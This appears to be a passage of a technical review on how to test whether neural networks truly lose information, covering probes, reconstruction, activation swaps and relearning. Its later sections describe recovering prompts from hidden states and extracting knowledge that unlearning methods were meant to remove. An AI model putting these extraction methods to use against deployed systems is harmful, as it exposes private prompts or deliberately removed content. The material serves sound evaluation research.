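Unlike an ordinary classification loss, the loss in *supervised contrastive learning* directly penalises differences within a class, because it pulls together the representations of images with the same label and pushes others apart. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-100, using its 20 groups of classes as the labels. The accuracy of linear probes for the 100 classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell to a low value, while accuracy on the groups did not fall. Before the fall, the probes had reached high accuracy for some classes, such as roads and rockets, in some cases about 80%.

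Kleinman and colleagues' classifier kept its fine information with either a batch size of 512 or a learning rate of 0.01. Xue and colleagues used both settings and still saw forgetting, so forgetting does not always require small batches or large steps. When they added a second loss that rewards telling individual images apart, final accuracy on the 100 classes rose from 26.1% to 41.4%.

Xue and colleagues also analysed a linear model in which the amount of information lost can be calculated. Every solution that minimises the contrastive loss gives all training images of a class the same representation. Some of these solutions still separate the subclasses in new images, but the one with the smallest weights does not. In that solution, if the subclass feature averages zero over the data, its contribution to the representation is exactly zero, which is strict erasure. If the feature has a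 different average, a small contribution can remain, and it shrinks as the training set grows. Xue and colleagues prove that gradient descent can learn the subclass feature early in training, but they show only by simulation that it loses the feature later. They conjecture that a bias towards simple solutions is responsible.

Language model training, by contrast, rewards fine distinctions, because the model has to predict which noun comes next, not just that a noun does. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves that if a category contains two words and the context helps to choose between them, the representations within that category cannot collapse. Their spread must be at least proportional to the information that the context provides about the choice.

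Abrahao also broke down the variation in the activations of 14 language models. Differences between contexts that lead to the same next word made up 79% to 91% of the variation in all but one model, while differences between broad word categories usually made up 4% to 12%. In Pythia models, the share from broad categories peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand training steps, fell to between 5% and 7% by the middle of training, and then partly recovered in four of six model sizes. The models' predictions improved throughout training.

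The share could have fallen without the models removing anything. It drops if the category differences keep their size while the rest of the variation grows, as when (a, b) becomes (100a, b).

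## Does rebuilding the input show that a property survived?

A probe tests one property at a time and needs labelled examples of it. Rebuilding the input from the representation can test many properties at once. Suppose a property Y is some function f of the input X, and a decoder g rebuilds the input exactly from the representation Z, so that X = g(Z). Then

Y = f(g(Z)),

and the representation determines the property. A decoder that recovers every pixel of a photograph has also recovered the number of dogs in it, even though nobody trained it to count dogs.

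A failed reconstruction doesn't show that the property was lost, because the decoder may have failed to recover only an unrelated part of the input. For example, if the input (a, b) is represented as (a, 0), no decoder can rebuild the input, but a is still perfectly readable.

Most reconstructions are approximate, and an approximate reconstruction guarantees that a property survived only if the error is small enough. Suppose any two inputs that differ in the property are at least a distance δ apart. If the reconstruction is less than δ/2 from the true input, then the possible input nearest to the reconstruction has the same value of the property as the true input. But δ can be tiny. For example, adding a collar to a photograph of a cat changes only a few pixels.

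Researchers use several kinds of reconstruction. *Exact inversion* recovers the original input. *Approximate decoding* trains a second network on pairs of representations and inputs to produce a close copy of the input. *Optimisation-based inversion* runs a guess at the input through the original network, compares the resulting representation with the recorded one, and adjusts the guess to bring the two closer. It needs no trained decoder.

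### Reconstruction error over the course of training

In *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, Schneider and Prabhushankar (2023) trained a ResNet-10, a VGG-11 and a linear classifier on standard small-image datasets. At iterations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, they fitted a new decoder to rebuild the image from a layer's activations. The reconstruction error stayed nearly constant for the first few iterations, then fell, and then rose again while the classifier's accuracy kept improving. This pattern was clearest near the output and not noticeable in layers close to the input.

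They explain the rise with a simplified dataset. Each class has its own group of input attributes, which are zero for examples of every other class. Half the examples in each class are weak, with attributes equal to 1, and the other half are strong, with attributes equal to a larger number k. The network has a single layer followed by a softmax, which turns its scores into class probabilities. A linear decoder is trained to rebuild the attributes from those probabilities.

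Suppose k is 3 and there are ten classes. Early in training, the network might give the correct class a probability of 0.11 for weak examples and 0.13 for strong ones, while examples of other classes get about 0.10. The attribute is 1 for weak examples, 3 for strong ones and 0 for the rest, so the probability rises nearly linearly with the attribute and a linear decoder works well. Strong examples reach high probabilities first, and weak ones catch up later. By the end, the probability might be 0.9999 for weak examples and almost exactly 1 for strong ones. The linear decoder can then do little better than output 2, the average of 1 and 3, for both.

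In this model, the error rises because the format changes. A nonlinear decoder could still distinguish 0.9999 from 1, given enough digits. The difference is even clearer in the scores that enter the softmax, because tripling an example's attributes triples its scores. But in the real networks, the error also rose when the decoder took these scores as input, so the softmax's flattening effect can't fully explain the rise.

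Schneider and Prabhushankar describe the information in the upper layers as "lost or difficult to retrieve". Their decoders were nonlinear, but all had the same design and were trained for 30 epochs with the same learning rate. The error could therefore have risen because the later activations were harder to learn from. Training some of the late decoders for longer, or on rescaled activations, would help test this.

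They also fitted linear classifiers for labels that the network had not trained on. They used features from a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 to predict the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and features from a network trained on CIFAR-10 to predict whether red, green or blue was the strongest colour in the image. Accuracy on these tasks rose to a clear peak and then fell, and the peak tended to be near the point where reconstruction error was lowest. This links reconstruction directly to falling probe curves. But a change of format can hurt both a decoder and a linear classifier, so their agreement is not independent evidence of erasure.

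### Why average error is a poor guide to one property

Reconstruction can also improve while probe accuracy falls. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, trained *autoencoders*, networks that learn to compress an input and rebuild it. Linear probes for image class were most accurate after 16 epochs in a convolutional network and after only 6 of 100 epochs in a vision transformer. Probe accuracy then declined while reconstruction error on new images continued to fall.

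Pixel error counts every pixel equally, and the largest differences between images often have little to do with the property of interest. Suppose the input is (100a, b), and measure a reconstruction by R², the share of the input's variance that it accounts for:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the input).

The first number contributes 10,000 to the total variance, and the second contributes 1. If a representation keeps a and erases b, the input can be reconstructed as (100a, 0), with an R² of 0.9999. If it keeps b and erases a, the R² is only 0.0001, even though b is perfectly readable.

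In photographs, too, the components that matter most for reconstruction can be less useful for classification. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) splits images into components ordered by how much of the pixel variance they explain. A classifier given only the top components, which explain 90% of the variance, reached 45% accuracy on TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs. One given only the bottom components, which explain 20%, reached 55%. The paper also reports autoencoders with the same reconstruction error whose representations supported anything from 50% to almost 90% accuracy on a ten-class task. The mismatch between reconstruction and classification was much smaller for images without backgrounds, where most of the variation comes from the object.

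Filters that pass on less total information can still give a better reconstruction of the input. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* tests this with Gaussian inputs and added noise, where both reconstruction R² and mutual information have exact values. In three layers of a ResNet-18, the trained filters passed on less information than random filters at every noise level. Yet in two of those layers, the trained filters had the higher R² at low noise, because they preserved the directions in which the input varied most.

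The choice of decoder also affects the result. In another test in the same paper, on tiny black-and-white image patches, the best possible decoder ranked task-trained and random encoders in the same order as mutual information in 90.1% of pairs, compared with 67.8% for a linear decoder. Comparing an early checkpoint with a late one is similar, because the network starts from random weights.

### Recovering text by search

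Language models allow much more exact reconstruction because a prompt consists of tokens from a finite vocabulary, which a search can try one by one. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that decoder-only models almost surely give different prompts different representations, and they built an algorithm called SIPIT that uses such a search.

SIPIT needs the model's weights and the recorded representation at every position of one layer. The first representation depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces it. It keeps that token, tries candidates for the second position, and continues to the end of the prompt. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of size V takes at most T × V trials. In practice it takes far fewer, because the algorithm uses gradients to order the candidates.

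In a test on GPT-2 Small, SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long. A tenth of the prompts were random strings. It took 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried candidates in random order. An older method that searches for approximate prompts recovered none of them. Because SIPIT recovered them all, that failure isn't evidence that the activations lacked the information. SIPIT also tolerates noise if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

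SIPIT needs the representation at every position, but a probe often reads only one, which limits what these results show about probes. If the third word of a prompt names a city, SIPIT identifies the city from the representation at the third position. It uses the last representation only to identify the last token, given all the earlier ones, so its success doesn't show that anyone could feasibly recover the city from the last position alone. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials when every position is available. With only the last position, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts to check. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

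*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studies a slower method that reveals more about how such searches fail. It also works through the positions in order, using the last layer of GPT-2 Small. At each position, it adjusts a continuous vector in place of the token's embedding until the model's output at that layer matches the recorded one. It then looks for real tokens close to that vector and tests them in the model.

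With 1,000 adjustment steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens, the method recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. Słowikowski and Majewski credit the wider choice of candidates, but the extra steps probably helped too. In a separate test with candidates held at 2,000, doubling the steps to 2,000 raised the success rate to about 84%.

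Most errors involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and the comma. The embeddings of these tokens lie close together, so a small error in the continuous vector can produce the wrong token. Rare words and names were easier to recover. A researcher who judged survival by this method's success rate might therefore conclude that the model preserves names better than articles, when the difference comes from the search.

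Unlike an ordinary decoder, the search can detect its own errors by running the chosen token through the model and comparing the result with the recorded representation. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for correct ones. A large mismatch means the search picked the wrong token, and a better search may still find the right one.

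### Why a successful search says little about later layers

A later layer receives the activations once and transforms them with fixed weights. It can't repeatedly run candidate texts through the layers below and compare the results, as SIPIT does. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT tried about 270 candidates per token, a search similar to the attack on RSA described earlier. Even after the search has recovered the text, somebody still has to work out the property from it. For example, recovering a film review word for word doesn't show that any layer can tell whether the review is positive.

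For the same reason, search can't detect reformatting. Given (a, b), (a, ab) or (a, 0.01b), trying all four possible inputs recovers b each time. Search success would stay at 100% throughout training while a linear probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 50%. An untrained language model is also injective, so successful search doesn't show that training contributed anything.

Search is more informative when it finds two inputs that differ in the property but have the same representation, or representations closer than a stated noise level. Such a pair shows that the representation can't distinguish those two inputs at that noise level. A single pair does not amount to erasure, but finding such a partner for most inputs in a test set would be stronger evidence of loss than any number of failed probes.

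### Detail that comes from the decoder

A decoder learns what inputs usually look like, so it can fill in details that are missing from the representation. Suppose the representation contains no information about b. A decoder trained to minimise squared error outputs 0, the average of +1 and −1, and its squared error is 1. A generative decoder, which produces realistic examples instead of averages, outputs +1 or −1 at random. Its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, or 2 on average. The second reconstruction looks more like a real input but is less accurate on average. In images, the first decoder produces a blur and the second produces sharp detail that may be wrong.

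This problem has arisen in research that uses brain recordings to reconstruct the picture a person was looking at. *BrainBits* (2024) restricted how much of the recorded signal several such methods could use. A small percentage of the data was enough for the image generators to produce seemingly faithful pictures, so what the generators had learned about typical images must have supplied much of the rest.

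*Train the Model, Not the Reader* audited text explanations of a language model's activations and found a similar weakness. The explanations come from a *natural-language autoencoder*. One part of it turns an activation into a short text meant to explain it, and the other tries to rebuild the activation, rather than the original input, from the text alone. On a released system for Qwen-2.5-7B, the reconstructions scored 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for comparing them with activations from unrelated inputs.

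Dingeto then changed one specific claim in an explanation at a time and measured how much the score dropped. Changing a claim made a detectable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims (4.2% with the most sensitive threshold and 1.6% with the strictest). Paraphrasing the whole explanation lowered the score only to 0.75, while masking its content words lowered it to 0.04. The score therefore depended mostly on the text's general meaning and hardly at all on individual details.

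The 2% is a lower bound, because the test often misses claims that do reflect the activation. In one control where the topic was known to be present, a related procedure recovered it only 28% of the time. Dingeto considers the contrast between general and specific content more reliable. After correction for chance, linear probes on single positions recovered the general topic with about 18% accuracy and specific facts with about 6%. Dingeto infers that most of the specifics are absent from the activation, although weak linear probes can't establish that.

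A reconstruction score is harder to interpret when the decoder was trained together with the part that supplies its input, because the two can develop a private code. In an experiment with artificial stories, one story was about Mia in a forest with a compass, but the explanation given to the decoder placed her at a market with a mirror. The reconstruction still scored 0.94, and replacing "market" or "mirror" with another word lowered the score. The false words carried information that the decoder had learned to use during the joint training. When Dingeto substituted a decoder trained separately, the reconstruction mostly stopped depending on such words. Read literally, the explanation suggests that the story's details were lost, while the score suggests that they survived.

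### Scoring the property itself

A more useful test is to rebuild the input and score only the property in question. At each checkpoint, the researcher fits a decoder, uses it to rebuild inputs it wasn't fitted on, and has a person or a fixed classifier label the property in each reconstruction. The score is the share of correct labels rather than the average error. For the input (100a, b), the reconstruction (100a, 0) has an R² of 0.9999 but scores 50% on b.

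Researchers should compare the reconstruction score with that of a decoder that doesn't receive the representation. Otherwise they can't tell how much of the score comes from the decoder's knowledge of typical inputs. *BrainBits* proposes such a baseline for brain recordings, along with an estimate of the best score the method could reach and a curve showing how the score grows with the amount of signal.

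For fine details, a decoder that receives nothing at all can be too weak a comparison. Suppose a network learns to tell bananas from limes, and the question is whether it still represents their colour. Half the photographs show bananas, of which 90% are yellow and 10% green. The other half show limes, of which 90% are green and 10% yellow. The scores might be:

| What the decoder receives | Colour correct in all photographs | Colour correct for green bananas and yellow limes |
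|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Only the kind of fruit | 90% | 0% |
| Early representation | 99% | 95% |
| Late representation | 90% | 0% |

A decoder given only the kind of fruit can score as well as one given the late representation, so the late representation's 40-point lead over a decoder that receives nothing is not enough to show that colour survived. The baseline should instead be a decoder that receives the training label, much as conditional probing gives its baseline to both probes. Testing on unusually coloured fruit makes the difference even clearer, because a decoder that guesses each fruit's typical colour gets all of these examples wrong.

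The early representation contains colour information beyond the kind of fruit, since its decoder beats this stricter baseline and, by the data-processing inequality, can't have added information about the individual photograph. The late result is inconclusive because, if colour contributes little to the total pixel error, training does little to make the decoder reproduce it. A classifier trained on real photographs may also misclassify blurred reconstructions. The researcher can give colour more weight in the decoder's training or retrain the classifier on reconstructions, but either change makes the method more like an ordinary nonlinear probe for colour.

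Without such changes, the decoder learns from unlabelled inputs, so it can't have memorised a label for each word or object as a large probe might. Researchers can also use it to test for properties that nobody had thought of when training it. For a single property with plenty of labels, a well-tuned nonlinear probe is usually the more sensitive test, because it is trained specifically to predict that property.

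## Does the network still use the information, and can retraining restore it?

Probes and reconstructions measure what a researcher can extract from the activations. But activations can contain a property that has no effect on the network's output, and the weights can retain most of what the network needs to compute a property that its activations no longer contain. So it takes separate evidence to show that a property is present in the activations, that it affects the output, and that it can be recovered from the weights.

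Suppose a network represents its input as (a, b) at a middle layer and computes the score 2a + 3b from it. If training changes the later layers so that the score becomes 2a, then b is still in the activations but the network no longer uses it. If training instead sets the one weight that carries b into the middle layer to zero, the representation becomes (a, 0). The earlier layers may still compute b, in which case changing that one weight would bring it back.

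### Removing a property to see whether the output changes

To test whether the output depends on a property, researchers can delete the property from the representation and run the rest of the network on the result. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT's last-layer representations in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. They deleted each property with INLP, which repeatedly trains linear classifiers and removes the directions they use.

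Deleting any part of a representation can make BERT's predictions worse, so worse predictions don't prove that BERT used the deleted property. One control deletes the same number of random directions. Another gives BERT the correct label for each word as an extra input and retrains the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage. Otherwise, the deletion must have removed something else as well.

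| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Word accuracy before deletion | After deleting random directions | After deleting the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
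| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The clearest evidence that the network uses the information is for broad parts of speech. Deleting them lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for deleting random directions, and giving the labels back restored all of the lost accuracy. A probe could also read phrase boundaries easily, but deleting them slightly raised word-prediction accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers. They found no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance for word prediction, although six properties are too few to rule one out.

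The result for grammatical relations is weaker. BERT has only 768 activations per token, and deleting even random directions, 738 of them, lowers accuracy to 12.3%. Giving the labels back raised accuracy only to 73.8%, so the deletion had removed other information too.

In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, accuracy was about 58% before any deletion. Deleting the information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for deleting random directions. So BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries when it predicts a hidden word from context.

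Elazar and colleagues argue that a network cannot use a property if a probe for it scores no better than chance. That is true only if the probe can compute everything the later layers can. With (a, ab), the linear classifiers can't detect b, so amnesic probing deletes nothing and shows no effect for b, even if the later layers multiply the two numbers and rely heavily on the result.

### Why deleting one direction is not enough

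Many studies delete only the direction that a probe uses, which amounts to one round of INLP. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this edit doesn't test whether a network needs the probed property, because a new probe can usually find the property again. Suppose a network stores a property b twice, as (b, b), and the probe reads the first number. The edit produces (0, b), and a refitted probe reads b perfectly from the second number. The network fails if its later layers use the first number and works as before if they use the second, but b is still available in both cases, so neither result shows how the network would perform without b.

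Jiang trained small networks on three tasks: tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones (parity), combining rearrangements of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. The networks included transformers and Mamba, a recurrent alternative. After Jiang deleted one direction, refitted probes stayed within 0.02 of their original accuracy in 58 of 60 networks. In the bracket task, the networks lost nearly a third of their task accuracy after the deletion, but the refitted probes were as accurate as before.

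Deleting many directions with INLP removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type. Deleting equally many random directions removed at most 4%, and deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% on parity and rearrangements. Many of these networks still had some readable information when Jiang stopped at 100 deletions, so removing all of it might have reduced accuracy further.

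The exception was Mamba on parity, where the average loss was 46%. In one of those networks, a refitted probe scored 0.514 after 23 deletions, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the network still solved the task as well as before. The deletions were made at the last of its four layers, so the output depended entirely on the altered activations. The parity must still have been in them, in a form or at a scale that the linear probe could not detect.

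The number of deleted directions also matters. In the bracket task, deleting 100 random directions from layers with 128 activations removed between 31% and 64% of the accuracy above chance. With 32 directions, the comparison was much clearer for the transformer, which lost 83% when the directions came from probes and 4% when they were random.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Another way to test for use is to replace the property instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ only in the property, then copies an activation from one run into the same place in the other. If the network uses the property through that activation, the output should move towards that of the input that supplied it. If s₀ is the original score, s₁ the score for the other input and s the score after the swap, the share of the difference that the swap transfers is

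(s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀).

Jiang applied this to a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned for the same kinds of task. A swap near the end of the network transferred 97.5% of the difference on parity and 98.4% on brackets. Deleting a single direction can have almost no effect, even at places where the activation largely determines the answer.

Swapping the whole representation doesn't require knowing how the network stores the property. The swap changes b correctly whether the format is (a, b), (a, ab) or (a, 0.01b). It also inserts an activation that the network produced, whereas a deletion can create one that never occurs naturally.

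Swapping only part of a representation is riskier. Suppose two inputs both have b = +1, but one has a = +1 and the other a = −1. In the format (a, ab), their representations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Copying the second number of (−1, −1) into (1, 1) gives (1, −1), which represents b = −1, a value neither input had. Jiang also cites Makelov and colleagues, who found that a partial swap can change the output through a normally dormant pathway.

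Swapping every activation in a layer is also uninformative, because the later layers then receive exactly what they would have received from the other input, so the share is always 100%. To test whether the network uses the property at the place a probe reads, the researcher should swap only the activations there.

### Tracking use across checkpoints

The table below shows how far linear erasure and the swap each move the score for several possible checkpoints of the two-number network. Linear erasure removes whatever a linear probe can use to predict b. The swap exchanges the whole representation between two inputs with the same a and opposite values of b.

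| Representation | Score the network computes | Refitted linear probe for b | Effect of linear erasure | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 2a + 3b | 100% | 3 | 6 |
| (a, ab) | 2a + 3b | 50% | 0 | 6 |
| (a, b) | 2a | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| (a, ab) | 2a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| (a, 0) | 2a | 50% | 0 | 0 |

If training moves the network from the first row to the second, the linear probe's accuracy falls to chance but the swap has the same effect as before, which suggests that training re-encoded the information. This evidence doesn't require a better probe, because the swap could change the output only if the activations for the two inputs differed.

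The swap has no effect in the last three rows, although b is fully present in two of them. So if the effect falls during training, the network may only have stopped using the property. The researcher still needs probes to find out whether the property is there.

Linear erasure does not detect the re-encoding, because the effect of erasure falls to zero along with the probe's accuracy. Both declines can have the same cause, so they are not independent evidence that the property is gone. If the probe's accuracy has fallen but erasure has the same effect as before, the network still uses the part that remains linearly readable.

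Probe directions drift during training, so researchers need to refit them at every checkpoint before deleting them. They should delete the same number each time and compare the damage with that from deleting random directions. The layer where a probe works best may not be the layer where the network uses the information most. In a Pythia model that Jiang fine-tuned on brackets, probe accuracy was highest at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7, where performance fell by 30 points.

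Comparing swap effects across training also requires a common scale. If the later layers double all their scores during training, a swap moves the output twice as far even if the probed layer hasn't changed. The transferred share corrects for this, but it becomes unstable when the two inputs produce nearly equal scores. Also reporting the total difference s₁ − s₀ would show whether the output still depends on the property.

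### Knowledge that the output no longer shows

So far, the property has been something the input determines, such as a word's part of speech. But a question about a fact, such as the year an organisation was founded, doesn't contain the answer. An injective model preserves the question perfectly, but the answer has to come from the weights.

*Unlearning* methods train a model to lose chosen knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of success. Imagine training the model many times, with the correct answer Y to a question varying at random between, say, 1948 and 1949. If θ stands for the trained weights and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, the method has removed the answer when

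I(U(θ);Y) = 0.

In other words, nobody could tell from the final weights which answer the model had learned. Researchers can't calculate whether this is true of a real language model, so they look for ways to restore the answer.

A model can represent information that doesn't affect its output. A language model's output layer gives every token a score, and only the differences between scores affect the softmax probabilities. Scores of 2 and 1 therefore give the same result as 5 and 4. If moving a representation in some direction raises all the scores equally, information stored along that direction has no effect on the output.

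Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turn this into a theorem about sensitive content S, the representation R, the next token Z and the text so far C:

I(S;R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

I(S;Z|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

Here, μ is the average position along the direction for a given value of S, Var(μ) is its variance, and N is another measure of its spread. The representation also has Gaussian noise along the direction, unrelated to S, with standard deviation τ. The number ε measures how unequally a step in that direction changes the scores. It depends on the output layer, while N and τ depend on the layers below. If ε is zero, the next token adds no information about S to what the text provides, but R can still contain a large amount of information about S. The two bounds are not quite comparable, because only the one for the next token excludes information that the text already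 provides.

They then trained decoders to generate answers from the inner layers of models that had undergone unlearning. They trained each decoder on some of the questions and tested it on others. Across three benchmarks, the decoders recovered substantial information that no longer appeared in the models' answers. In one example, the correct answer was 2005. After three different unlearning methods, the models output 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders at layer 28 still produced 2005.

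A single correct year could be a lucky guess, and a decoder trained on similar questions learns which answers are typical. To measure how much of the decoder's accuracy comes from retained knowledge, a researcher would have to train the same decoder on a model that never saw the material.

Conversely, knowledge can remain in the weights but be hard to read from the activations. Deeb and Roger mention an unlearning method that disturbs the activations for unwanted topics. Probes on the resulting models do poorly, but other researchers have still extracted the knowledge from them.

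### Relearning tests

In a relearning test, a researcher briefly retrains a network and measures how quickly a lost ability returns. If it returns faster than the network could have learned it from the new examples alone, the weights must have retained something useful. The researcher can test lost decodability the same way by refitting a probe after each stage of retraining.

Retraining on the lost material has an obvious weakness, because the examples may teach it again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others. They chose facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some gives little help with the rest. If the untrained facts return too, the unlearning had mostly hidden them. They measure the result as

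recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

Both models received the same retraining, so practice with the question format doesn't count as recovered knowledge. For facts that Llama 3 had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods, at settings that reduced other abilities by no more than 5%.

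The recovery rate overstates how much knowledge survived because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. Suppose the questions have four options and the original model scores 60%. A recovery rate of 88% then means the retrained model scores 52.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the retrained model would have 27.8 of the original 35 points above chance, or 79%, which is still most of the knowledge.

For comparison, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented people. After unlearning, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, while the third's was still high. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a recovery rate below 35% would be close to that score. There is no such comparison for facts learned in pretraining, because it would require pretraining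 another model without them.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can detect knowledge they knew was present. They taught the birthdays to the lower half of a model's layers, froze those layers, and trained the upper half to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

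A failed relearning test is less conclusive than a successful one. Deeb and Roger note that if a model stored each fact in a different part of its weights, retraining on some facts might not restore the others.

Freezing the network up to the probed layer and retraining only the layers above it can help show whether the information remains. If the ability returns quickly, the existing activations still contain enough information to support it. If the lower layers have to change as well, the activations may have lost the property or may hold it in a form that the upper layers can't easily learn to use.

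### Probe scores that return after more fine-tuning

In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) tested whether further training can reverse a fall in probe accuracy. They fine-tuned BERT on several tasks and refitted linear probes for features such as whether two neighbouring words had swapped places. After five epochs of training to spot duplicates in 364,000 pairs of questions, probe accuracy on swapped words fell from 83.2% to 54.1% (guessing would score 50%).

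The fall depended mainly on how many times training updated the weights. With 7,000 pairs instead of 364,000, accuracy dropped only to 77.5%. But when Mehrafarin and colleagues trained on the small set for as many steps as one pass through the large set, the two models' scores differed by 0.1 points.

They then fine-tuned some models on a second task. Training only on film reviews lowered the score for swapped words by 5.8 points, and training only on whether sentences are grammatical raised it by 6.2. When models were trained on both in succession, the score was close to what the last task alone would produce, so grammar training reversed the fall caused by film reviews. But fine-tuning on 3,600 pairs of possible paraphrases did not reverse the much larger fall caused by the duplicate questions.

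Mehrafarin and colleagues describe the first case as recovery, but we can't tell from the experiment whether BERT recovered the old information or learned it again. Swapped words often make a sentence ungrammatical, so the grammar task may have taught BERT to detect them again. They also compared against a model fine-tuned once on the final task, not the original BERT. The failure with paraphrases is equally unclear, because the paraphrase dataset has about a hundredth as many examples as the question dataset, and longer retraining might have restored the score.

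### Comparing with a network that never learned it

The main objection to all these recovery tests is that general features can help a network quickly learn a task it never saw, just as they can help a refitted probe succeed on that task. For example, a network that has never seen a zebra may still represent stripes and four-legged animals, so a little training could teach it to name zebras.

*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The paper studies image networks (and one text classifier) that had unlearned one class, in a setting where separate organisations hold different parts of each input and share activations. Its "recovery" score is the accuracy of a new linear probe that separates the forgotten class from the others using the network's existing activations, without retraining the network.

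Probes on networks trained from scratch without the class scored between 54% and 83% on six datasets. Yu and colleagues therefore count only the *forgetting gap*, the difference in probe score between the unlearned network and a network that never saw the class. On chest X-rays, one unlearning method reduced the network's own accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, but the probe scored 94.7%. The probe scored 79.2% on a network that had never seen the class, so only the difference of about 15 points is evidence of retention.

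Even that difference may reflect format more than information. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the linear probe scored 88.1% on the unlearned network and 83.3% on the never-trained one. With a small nonlinear probe, the scores were 87.1% and 86.7%, so the gap shrank from 4.8 points to 0.4. The never-trained network apparently held nearly as much usable information about the class, but in a less linear form. On the X-rays, the nonlinear probe still showed a gap of about 12 points, which is better evidence that unlearning had left some information behind.

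A probe score below the never-trained level doesn't show that a method selectively erased the class. One method scored 9.4 points below that level on the X-rays, but it had damaged the network's features in general, reducing accuracy on the other classes from about 93% to 34%.

Relearning speed needs the same comparison, as an experiment by Luo and colleagues shows. They pretrained a small language model on documents that mixed English and French, then continued training on English alone. The model stopped writing French within about 100 steps, but its representations of French sentences changed only later. When they retrained it on mixed text after 100 steps of English, its French recovered almost immediately. After 1,000 or more steps of English, recovery took nearly as long as for a model trained only on English.

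That English-only model still learned French faster than a network with random weights, because training on one language helps a network learn another. Without the English-only model for comparison, the late checkpoints would have appeared to retain information about French, when most of their advantage came from training on English.

Slow relearning does not prove erasure either. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with an artificial grammar, relearning the abandoned expressions began to take longer while linear probes could still read the hidden symbols almost perfectly. Continued fine-tuning had made those expressions less and less likely, and retraining first had to undo this. For the simplest rules, relearning took longer than learning from random weights, whatever the starting checkpoint. For the higher-level rules, relearning was much faster than learning from scratch until the representations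 changed, and then most of the advantage disappeared. These relearning times come from a single training run.

A claim that weights retained a property therefore needs a control network with the same design and the same training except for the material in question, retrained in the same way. Suppose the networks need these numbers of examples to reach a target accuracy:

| Network | Examples needed |
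|---|---|
| Random weights | 10,000 |
| Trained, but never on this material | 1,000 |
| Learned the material and then lost it | 900 |
| Learned the material and still has it | 50 |

The network that lost the material needs 9,100 fewer examples than a network with random weights, out of a possible saving of 9,950 (91%). It needs 100 fewer than the network that never had the material, out of a possible 950 (11%). Only the second percentage measures how much of this material the network retained.

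Chance differences between retraining runs can also matter, so researchers should repeat the retraining from each checkpoint. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) used repeated runs to study a different response, the effect of briefly increasing weight decay in small transformers. Training continued three times from each checkpoint, and the effect after 500 steps was highly reproducible, with a reliability of 0.934 out of 1. Fifteen measurements of the weights, activations and gradients helped predict this effect within a training run, but they did not reliably identify checkpoints from different runs that would respond alike. Checkpoints with similar measurements may therefore relearn at different speeds, which only retraining would reveal.

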